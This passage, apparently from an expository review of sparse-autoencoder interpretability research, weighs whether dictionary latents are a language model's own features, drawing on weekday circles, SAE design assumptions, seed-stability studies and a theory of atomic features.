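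Suppose a researcher tests the hypothesis that the model has seven separate day features. The hypothesis passes every test. The reconstruction is perfect, so subtracting it leaves no remainder that could reveal a mistake, as the remainder might in the physicists' check. Each latent is active on new texts about its own day and on no others. Ablating the Monday latent moves Monday's activation to the centre of the circle, where it no longer indicates any day. The ablation does not affect the other six days, because the Monday latent is inactive on them.

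The rival hypothesis, that the model has one circular variable whose value is the angle, predicts all the same results. For example, a point at the centre has no angle, so the ablation should erase the day under this hypothesis too.

The two hypotheses come apart over how the days are related. If there is one circular variable, "two days later" is a turn of 102.9 degrees whatever the starting day. A turn about the centre is a linear map, and a linear map of a plane has four unknown numbers, so two days and their destinations are enough to determine it. The map that takes Monday to Wednesday and Tuesday to Thursday is

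$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), and $M$ takes it to (0.62, −0.78), which is Sunday's position. The map works equally well for Wednesday, Thursday, Saturday and Sunday, although the fit used none of these as a starting day.

With a separate feature for each day of the week, a linear map fitted on Monday and Tuesday predicts nothing about the other five days. The dictionary represents Monday as a list with a one in first place and six zeros, and Tuesday as a list with its one in second place. A linear map on such lists has a separate column for each day, so fitting it on two days leaves the other five columns undetermined.

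We can measure the difference by shuffling the days. If they occupied the same seven points in a random order, a dictionary of the same kind would still reconstruct them perfectly, and each ablation would still erase one day. But a map fitted on two days would work for the other five in only 42 of the 5,040 possible orders, or 1 in 120.

| Result | Chance if seven separate features sit in a random order | Chance if the model has one circular variable |
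|---|---|---|
| Seven latents reconstruct every day exactly | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating a latent erases its own day and no other | 1 | 1 |
| A map fitted on two days works for the other five | 1/120 | 1 |

By Bayes's theorem, the map's success multiplies the odds in favour of the circular variable by 120, while the reconstruction and the ablations leave them unchanged.

A comparison removes dependence on the dictionary's vocabulary only with respect to the rival hypotheses it includes. Someone who believes in seven separate features can reply that their order need not be random. Neighbouring days appear in similar sentences, which might put the features in calendar order around a circle. This amended hypothesis also predicts that the map will work, so researchers need another result to test it against the circular variable, such as whether the points between two days have any meaning in the model's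 computation.

### Circles in real models

With the help of SAEs, researchers found something close to this circle in real language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, would be parts that never occur together.

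Engels and colleagues reasoned that an SAE would cover a two-dimensional feature with many similar directions, because the sparsity penalty discourages it from using two directions at once. They therefore grouped latents with similar directions. For each group, they reconstructed the activations using only that group's latents and examined the shape of the resulting points. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found one with the days of the week in order around a circle, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. They picked these out by eye, but an automatic score for irreducibility also ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th.

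In this case a dictionary led researchers to a structure that none of its latents expresses alone, so the argument about framing cannot show that starting from a dictionary confines researchers to its units. But Engels and colleagues did not get the idea of a circle from the SAE. Earlier researchers had already found circles in small networks trained on arithmetic that wraps around, as clock time does. Engels and colleagues also kept most of the dictionary's framing. They still treat an activation as a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular parts, but they allow a part to have more than one dimension. They say their results raise the question of whether individual latents are the right units for understanding a model's computation.

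They then tested whether models use the circle, with 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered 8, about what guessing would give, although it has a circle too. So finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to activations in Mistral and Llama using the known days. They then moved an activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as substituting the whole activation from a question about the other day. Neither step used an SAE, so the test avoids measurement dependence.

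They also tried the plane they found by grouping SAE latents from layer 8 of Mistral. At that layer, intervening on it raised the new answer's score above the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When they used both planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. The dictionary's plane evidently captured something that was not specific to one layer.

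A dictionary can also make a structure look tidier. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) reports that units from a close relative of the SAE trace a cleaner weekday circle in the model Gemma-2-2b than the raw activations do. The cleaner circle may be closer to what the model uses, or the dictionary may have discarded variation that the model also uses.

It is harder to tell whether the circle is one continuous variable. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that points between two days stand for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea on three models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved an early layer's activation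 around it at a constant speed. The model's later activations and output changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and quickly in between.

Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Gupta and colleagues also had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by between one and two hours. Sentences that left open which of two days was meant did not fill the gaps between days either. Their activations moved towards the centre and stayed in line with one of the two days.

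Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. This is close to the amended version of the seven-feature hypothesis. The dictionary's count of seven was right in an important respect, and the circle correctly describes how the seven are arranged. They caution that researchers do not yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the states a model uses, and that a concept with seven values may be unusually likely to look discrete. They also cite work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate.

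### Doing without the activations

Peng and colleagues give the main defence of working from an imperfect dictionary. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and use the labels in place of the latent, so "the activations are no longer needed". An unreliable latent then does little harm, because later checks can catch its errors. They contrast this with using a latent to detect a concept or steer towards it, where any fault in the latent directly harms the result. Their examples of easily checked claims are that a concept in headlines is associated with engagement and that a latent for addition is active when a model adds.

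The defence works well for the headlines. A person or a language model can mark which headlines express surprise without knowing that an SAE exists, so the test has no measurement dependence. The dictionary still affects which concepts the researchers think of, and it may have missed better ones. For example, readers may be responding to headlines that withhold information, which often also express surprise. But anyone can state that rival explanation in ordinary words, mark the same headlines for it and compare the two.

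In the addition example, by contrast, researchers can mark which prompts contain a sum without looking inside the model, but they have to read the latent to check whether it is active on those prompts. Even if the marks and the latent agreed perfectly, the latent might not be one of the model's own units. In the weekday example, marks for Tuesday would agree perfectly with the Tuesday latent whether the model had seven separate features or one circular variable.

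A distinction from philosophy explains the difference between the two examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a representation is about (its content) from the part of the network that carries that content (its vehicle). When researchers replace a latent with marks on texts, they keep the content and discard the vehicle. A claim about headlines needs only the content, but the claim that a model has a separate feature for Tuesday is about the vehicle.

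Researchers could partly address this difficulty by using the marks to train a classifier on the raw activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about Tuesday, and this finding does not depend on the SAE. But the classifier could succeed under either hypothesis, because it could pick out Tuesday even if the days were seven points on a circle.

Marked texts help even less with claims about how a model computes. In the rhyming couplet, marking passages about rabbits would not show whether the model had chosen the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. Peng and colleagues point out that the Anthropic researchers confirmed their interpretation by intervening on the model. They add that if the "rabbit" unit had been active for all animals, it would have been hard to tell planning from improvising. So the quality of the unit does matter to the conclusion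 in this case.

In another of their examples, a model works out 36 + 59. The researchers found one active unit for a last digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50, which together give 95. This is a claim about what the parts are and how they combine. Someone who divided the same activations differently might explain differently how the model reaches 95, and marking the prompts would not help to choose between the two explanations.

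### The unit as a hypothesis

To support claims about the model, then, researchers have to test the choice of unit as well as the label. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this one of their main recommendations in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They start from the premise that every conclusion about a mechanism depends partly on how the researcher measured it. Their first principle is to treat the explanatory object as a hypothesis that needs evidence, because researchers tend to assume that a model is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results, whether that is the neuron, the latent, the circuit or a pattern across many units.

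Their other principles separate questions that one successful experiment can lead researchers to confuse. A model may contain information that it does not use. Researchers may know that a component affects the output without knowing what it does, or know what each component does without knowing how they work together. Finally, researchers should find out what stays the same across conditions, such as different training runs, and then reconsider the unit they started with.

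Hu and colleagues suggest testing a unit by looking at the levels next to it. Researchers who find a selective neuron can check whether the rest of the population still carries the same information. Those who find a pattern across a population can check whether a few units are enough to explain the behaviour. For weekdays, this would mean comparing single latents with the group that spans the circle, as Engels and colleagues did.

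Neuroscientists went through a similar change. In the 1960s and 1970s, some proposed that single neurons stand for objects such as faces, but later researchers turned to the information that many neurons carry together. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues studied neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys, each of which fires most when the arm moves in a particular direction. A neuron that fires most for leftward movements looks like a "left" unit, but it also fires, less strongly, for many other movements. The direction of a reach is much clearer from the combined activity of the population. Neuroscientists have since studied how this population activity changes over time.

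Hu and colleagues also describe a direct test in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for features of a task and could still read those features from the remaining population. An investigator who had looked only for selective neurons would have missed this. But Hu and colleagues do not conclude that populations are always the better unit of analysis, because in some image networks, changing single interpretable units alters the model's behaviour as their labels suggest.

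Under Hu and colleagues' principles, researchers should compare units, but somebody still has to think of a unit worth comparing. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can search every possible level. People could consider the circle for weekdays as a rival because they already knew about calendars and modular arithmetic. A good rival may be much harder to find for a latent whose label is vague, or for one active on inputs that people do not naturally group together.

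Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists similarly study organs, cells and molecules without claiming that only one of these levels is real. Someone who wants to stop a model from mentioning Tuesdays might do best with seven latents, while someone who wants to explain how it answers calendar questions might need the circle. On this view, it is less damaging to find that a latent is not the only possible unit. But researchers still have to find out which units work best for a given purpose, and that requires comparing latents with other kinds of units.

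Psychologists faced the same difficulty more than a century ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, in a regular pattern. He explained this with one general factor of intelligence that contributes to every test, plus a factor specific to each test. If two tests depend on the general factor with strengths $g_i$ and $g_j$, their correlation should be $g_i g_j$, and Spearman's data roughly fitted this rule.

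In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that correlated test scores need no general factor. He made up artificial scores by throwing dice, in such a way that nothing contributed to all of them, and obtained much the same pattern. In the theory he went on to develop, the mind has a great many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them. If two tests draw on fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the elements, they share a fraction $p_i p_j$ on average, and their expected correlation is

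$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}.$$

This is Spearman's rule with $g_i = \sqrt{p_i}$. Tests that draw on 64% and 25% of the elements should correlate at 0.4, and so should tests that depend on a general factor with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. Thomson had shown that this pattern of correlations could not establish a general factor, though he had not ruled one out. Collecting more scores of the same kind would not have settled the question.

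## Evidence from mathematics and from comparing dictionaries

Researchers can study SAEs in the spirit of Thomson's reply to Spearman by working out mathematically which arrangements of features an SAE can find, and by training several dictionaries on the same activations to check whether the same latents recur. The mathematics supports the first premise of the argument about framing. The comparisons are harder to interpret, and according to a theory from October 2026, they are evidence that many latents are the model's own units after all.

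### What each encoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, found a common form for the encoders of several popular SAEs. Each encoder takes its list of latent scores, $v$, and replaces it with the nearest list in some permitted set $S$:

$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2.$$

For a ReLU encoder, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists in $S$ must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. The scores (2, −1, 0.5) become (2, 0, 0.5) under ReLU and (2, 0, 0) under TopK with $k = 1$. A third design, JumpReLU, sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Hindupur and colleagues describe it by combining two such projections.

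The choice of $S$ limits which activations a latent can respond to. A ReLU latent is active wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent is also active on one side of a flat boundary, so either kind can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's activations from all the others. A TopK latent is active only when its score is among the $k$ largest, which gives its region a more flexible shape. It works best for concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

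Suppose, for example, that a model represents size along a single line, with small things at 1, medium things at 2 and large things at 3. A ReLU latent is active on everything to one side of some point on the line, so if it is active at 2 it must also be active at 1 or at 3. So no ReLU latent will respond to medium things alone, however long the SAE trains.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE that can handle this case. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the latent's score is $-\lambda$ times the squared distance from the activation to the prototype. The permitted set contains all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, a medium thing gets scores of −1, 0 and −1, and the nearest permitted list is (0, 1, 0). Small things give (1, 0, 0) and large things give (0, 0, 1), so only medium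 things activate the second latent. The number of active latents can also vary between inputs.

### Data that break the assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data whose structure they knew. First they made clusters of points in a plane and treated each cluster as a concept. No straight line could separate the clusters nearest the origin from the rest. The researchers scored each latent by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the latent is active on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never above 0.5 on one that no line could separate. TopK did rather poorly on both, while SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.

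The second experiment used five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small $k$ worked for all five. The other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Similar differences appeared with real networks. In small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, some SpaDE latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched them less well. In the image model DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents matched the ten image classes more closely than the other designs' best latents did. The match was perfect for tench (a fish), English springer spaniels, French horns and petrol pumps.

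The experiments with artificial clusters are more convincing because the right answer is known. A perfect score on French horns means that a latent matches a human category, but the image model may divide things up differently. SpaDE also makes its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. Hindupur and colleagues point out that it can split a concept too finely, as it did with one of their clusters. They also note that they studied only concepts that exclude one another, although many texts are about several things at once. They recommend choosing an SAE design to suit what is already known about the model's activations, and do not claim that SpaDE is the best.

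Some assumptions are unavoidable, and Squires and Ravikumar (2026) make the reason precise in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They treat concepts as hidden causes of activations and ask when the activations determine the concepts. In one of their examples, there are only two possible activations, $u$ and $v$, and each occurs half the time. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one of which always produces $u$ and the other $v$. Another is that one concept is present three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the others, while a second concept, present the rest of the time, always produces $v$. Both explanations fit perfectly, because three quarters of two thirds is a half. But $v$ always comes from the same concept under the first explanation, and is equally likely to come from either concept under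 the second.

More data of the same kind would never be enough to identify a unique explanation. To find one, researchers must restrict the explanations they consider, and choosing an SAE design is one implicit way to do this.

### Two runs with different random seeds

Even with the design fixed, training can produce different SAEs. The encoder and decoder start from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

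The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less) both times. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine this high is unlikely to occur by chance.

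Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and dictionaries trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries did.

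Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The algorithm paired it with a latent in the other run that responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Such mismatches are only an inconvenience for discovery, since a researcher who trains more dictionaries will get more hypotheses to test. They are a more serious problem for the claim that a latent is one of the model's features, because the two runs described the same activations with different lists of latents, and neither list indicates which latents are the model's features.

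Agreement between dictionaries can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

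Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, and also used two dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller dictionaries were complete by moving latents into them from larger ones, which they call stitching. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. For instance, the dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the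 nearest latents in the dictionary of 768 had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it, and the smaller dictionary made larger errors on texts containing the phrase. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and new latents kept appearing at each increase in size that they tested.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. This "meta-SAE" described 49,152 latents using 2,304 units, with about four units per latent. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's units picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

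However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, and it can describe each latent only as a sparse sum of directions. Its results are good evidence that the large dictionary's latents are not the only reasonable units, but much weaker evidence that "German" and "scientist" are the real units.

Leask and colleagues use an example about coloured shapes to explain why larger dictionaries combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input is one shape in one colour. A dictionary with those six directions describes a blue square with two latents, each with an activation of 1, for a total activation of 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only the "blue square" latent, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact.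 If the loss includes a penalty on total activation, training favours the nine combinations, although the network has six features.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows more generally that for losses with this penalty, no latent in the best dictionary is active only when some other latent is active. The best dictionary therefore can't have separate latents for a general concept and for a special case of it. Small SAEs have had a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) that larger ones replaced with latents for the letters, the digits and encoded text. The loss leads to this split even if the network has a general feature for base64, so the split is no evidence that the network lacks one. Dorrell also shows that a wide enough dictionary keeps dividing its categories until every direction in which the data lie has its own latent.

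### Stable subspaces

When a latent doesn't reappear in a second run, the second dictionary may lack something the first one captured, or it may represent the same part of the activation space with different directions. To distinguish these possibilities, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

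About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing stable latents affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their being active less often. Labels mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable latents, whose labels more often described phrases. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

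Together, the unstable latents filled a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and that part was nearly the same from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They planted 80 features in general directions and another 20 in a single plane. The 80 turned up in nearly every run, but each direction found for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper on when separately trained networks agree, likewise predicts that the seed will affect single directions more than the subspaces they span.

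For these latents, then, the subspace is a better candidate for a unit than the individual latent, as with the plane containing the weekdays. But it is still a rough candidate. In GPT-2, the unstable latents effectively filled around 60% of the dimensions (some 450 to 500 out of 768), which is far from identifying a particular plane with a particular meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that all unstable latents arise in this way.

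They also compared different SAE designs on the same layer, and the results are a warning against treating stability as a measure of truth.

| Design | Average latents active | Variation explained | Latents in nearly every run | Latents in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

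The ReLU dictionaries agreed with each other most and described the activations least well. They were also trained with the penalty that favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". In that example, every run with enough latents would tend to learn the same nine combinations, so the runs could agree almost perfectly on units that the network does not have.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. It has an exact solution, so two runs on the same data give the same answer, but few people would conclude from this agreement that the components are a model's features.

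Still, an SAE's assumptions do not produce stable latents from every set of activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same TopK dictionaries on activations from a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Something about the trained model's activations makes the runs agree, though it could be a regularity rather than a set of separate features.

### A theory of atomic features

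Although this evidence seems to count against the idea that SAEs find a model's own units, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that we should expect the disagreements if such units exist and most dictionaries are too small to contain them all. Peng also co-wrote the defence of SAEs as tools for discovery, which did not depend on the latents being real features. The new paper makes that stronger claim and derives predictions from it.

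It starts from one postulate. Write $f(x)$ for the model's activation on a text $x$. Then there are $M$ directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and a list $z(x)$ of non-negative numbers with at most $K$ nonzero entries, such that for every text

$$f(x) = A\,z(x).$$

$M$ may be enormous, but $K$ is small. The directions must also be different enough that $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two different sparse lists then never give the same activation, so the activation determines which features are present. The entries of $z$ are the "atomic" features. The postulate is very close to the framing of an SAE, but it is a claim about the model.

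By the first theorem, the atoms are unique if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs in some texts, with enough variety in their strengths. No dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents per text. An exact dictionary with $M$ directions and at most $K$ active latents per text must be $A$ itself, apart from the order of the columns. One with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ latents on some texts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have had the proofs checked by computer.

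The theorem's result depends heavily on the requirement of variety. Among the coloured shapes, nothing was both blue and red, and blue and square were always equally strong in a blue square, so nine latents, used one at a time, could describe every input. The theorem's assumptions exclude such data.

More importantly, the theorem compares $A$ only with other sparse dictionaries. The seven weekday directions satisfy the postulate with $M = 7$ and $K = 1$, so they count as the unique atoms even if the model treats the day as one circular variable. The theorem therefore narrows the choice within the dictionary's vocabulary but does not remove vocabulary dependence. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg say that it does not prove that atoms exist, and that such a strong conclusion might even be a reason to doubt the postulate.

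The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, makes the theory testable. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible will closely match every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

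where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. For this, each atom must sometimes appear without each of the others. As dictionaries grow, they should therefore recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the share of the $i$th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Even if $C$ were 1, a dictionary of 4,096 latents would be guaranteed to recover only the 64 most common atoms. SAEs did much better in simulations with planted atoms. But because the guarantee is weak, the theory predicts "many" matches between dictionaries without giving a number, and a result of 30% might also have counted as a success.

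### Three predictions

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory on two large embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of about 90 million texts, and allowed more active latents in the larger dictionaries.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one, with a cosine of at least 0.7. At a size of 4,096, 72.6% of the latents for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron had such matches. When the researchers compared which texts the latents were active on, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. If larger dictionaries only divided concepts more finely, few latents from the small dictionary should have had such matches. Clusters from k-means, which assigns each text to the nearest of a fixed number of centres,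 became steadily smaller as their number grew, whereas the larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as the smaller ones and added narrow ones.

These results also help explain Paulo and Belrose's findings. With a different seed, 87% of the Gemini latents reappeared at a dictionary size of 4,096, but only 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose had looked mainly at large dictionaries, which have many rare latents. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies, but this would be expected even if there were no atoms. A latent that is active on many texts has a large effect on the loss, so any training run is likely to produce it, whether it is a feature of the model or a convenient summary of the data.

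The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg divided their datasets in two ways, once at random and once by whether they drew on Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match in a dictionary trained on other texts or on the full collection. For PCA directions the figure was usually about zero and never above 15%, so similarity between the texts is not enough to produce matches with every method. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because when the data vary about equally in two directions, a small change in the data can rotate the components a long way. The match rate for k-means centres across the same datasets would be more informative, since they too follow the places where texts cluster.

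Medium-sized dictionaries often lose a general latent when it splits. The theory's third and most surprising prediction is that the latent should return in larger dictionaries. The researchers tested this on three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of living things. For each category, they chose the best single latent on part of the data and scored it on the rest. The average score was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes at every level of all three hierarchies.

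For example, in the dictionary of 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of those starting with "ab". At 2,048 latents the figure was 24%, because a separate latent was active on most of the "ab" words instead. At 131,072 latents it was 95%, although that dictionary also had a separate "ab" latent.

However, the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents per text as the largest. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. This fits a modified version of their theory, in which the general latent never disappears if the limit is right, but it means that dictionary size alone did not restore the latent.

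It may also explain why their result differs from Dorrell's. Dorrell studied a penalty on the total of the latent activations, which latents for combinations reduce at any dictionary size. The atomic theory assumes a limit on the number of active latents and no penalty below it, so merging "blue" and "square" has no benefit in a large dictionary once the limit allows both to be active. Whether a general concept has its own latent may therefore depend on how the researcher chose to enforce sparsity.

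Results on images are less encouraging. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined SAEs that impose a hierarchy during training, either directly or as a side effect. They found sensible relations between latents, but specific latents systematically interfered with general ones. Sometimes a specific latent was active instead of the general one, and sometimes the general latent only weakened as the specific one strengthened. So far, the return of general latents has been found only in two text embedding models, with three sets of labels.

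Even when both levels of a hierarchy have a latent, the theory does not determine the latents' directions. If "cat" never appears without "pet", one can subtract some of the "pet" direction from the "cat" direction and compensate by raising the activation of "pet" whenever "cat" is active. The sum is unchanged, and each latent is still active on the same texts. The theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees only that dictionaries recover which texts each feature is active on. Steering with the "cat" direction could give different results in two dictionaries that are equally good according to the theory.

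### Trying a different kind of decomposition

The atomic theory answers part of the complaint about framing, because Peng, Kleinberg and Garg openly stated the assumption that features are sparse directions and derived consequences that contradicted what most researchers expected. Matches across sizes could have been rare, but they were not. The 70% figure measures agreement between dictionaries of one design, not the share of latents that are real features.

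Such agreement may add little evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a latent reappears in a second TopK dictionary with a probability of 0.9 if it matches a feature of the model, and 0.8 if it is a product of assumptions that all TopK dictionaries share. Seeing it reappear multiplies the odds that it matches a feature by only about 1.1. Another hundred runs would add little, because the shared assumptions would produce the same latent each time. Now suppose that a decomposition without those assumptions has a corresponding unit with a probability of 0.6 if the latent matches a feature, and 0.15 if it is a product of the assumptions. Finding that unit multiplies the odds by 4. Hacking's argument about optical and electron microscopes uses the same reasoning.

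SpaDE would be a natural choice for this comparison because it relies on distances to prototypes, while TopK relies on angles. A prototype is a point, not a direction, so researchers would have to match units by the texts they are active on. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg already do this to compare their two embedding models, whose vectors have different lengths. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in one model's dictionary had a partner in the other's with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. However, both dictionaries were TopK, and both models had processed the same texts.

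If SpaDE and TopK gave matching results, a claim based on them would no longer depend on the assumption about angles, but it would still depend on sparsity, which both designs assume. To test the sparsity assumption too, researchers would need other kinds of units, such as whole subspaces or groupings based on how later layers use the activations. They would also need to look beyond embedding models, because claims about how a model plans a rhyme or adds two numbers concern activations inside a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg name these activations as a natural next place to test their theory.

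Circles and similar shapes will not provide an easy test of the theory. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg took twelve latents related to months and recovered the curved arrangement of the year's 366 dates using only how active each latent was on each date. They argue that atoms that tend to be active together can produce such shapes, so finding these shapes is compatible with the theory.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 are more promising, because the two accounts of them make different predictions. If the latents are mixtures of rare atoms, runs with larger dictionaries and suitable sparsity should eventually find the same individual directions within the subspace that the latents share. If the subspace itself is the unit, different runs should keep finding different directions, however large the dictionaries.

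## Evidence from fresh data: exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Larger dictionaries might settle the question about unstable latents, but they also give researchers more chances to mistake a coincidence for a finding. For example, a researcher might test all 65,536 latents in a dictionary for an association with clicks when none of them has one. At a significance threshold of 0.001, about 66 latents will pass by chance. Each will have texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model can write a plausible label for them. Statisticians usually guard against this by separating the search for hypotheses from the test.

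### Exploring and confirming

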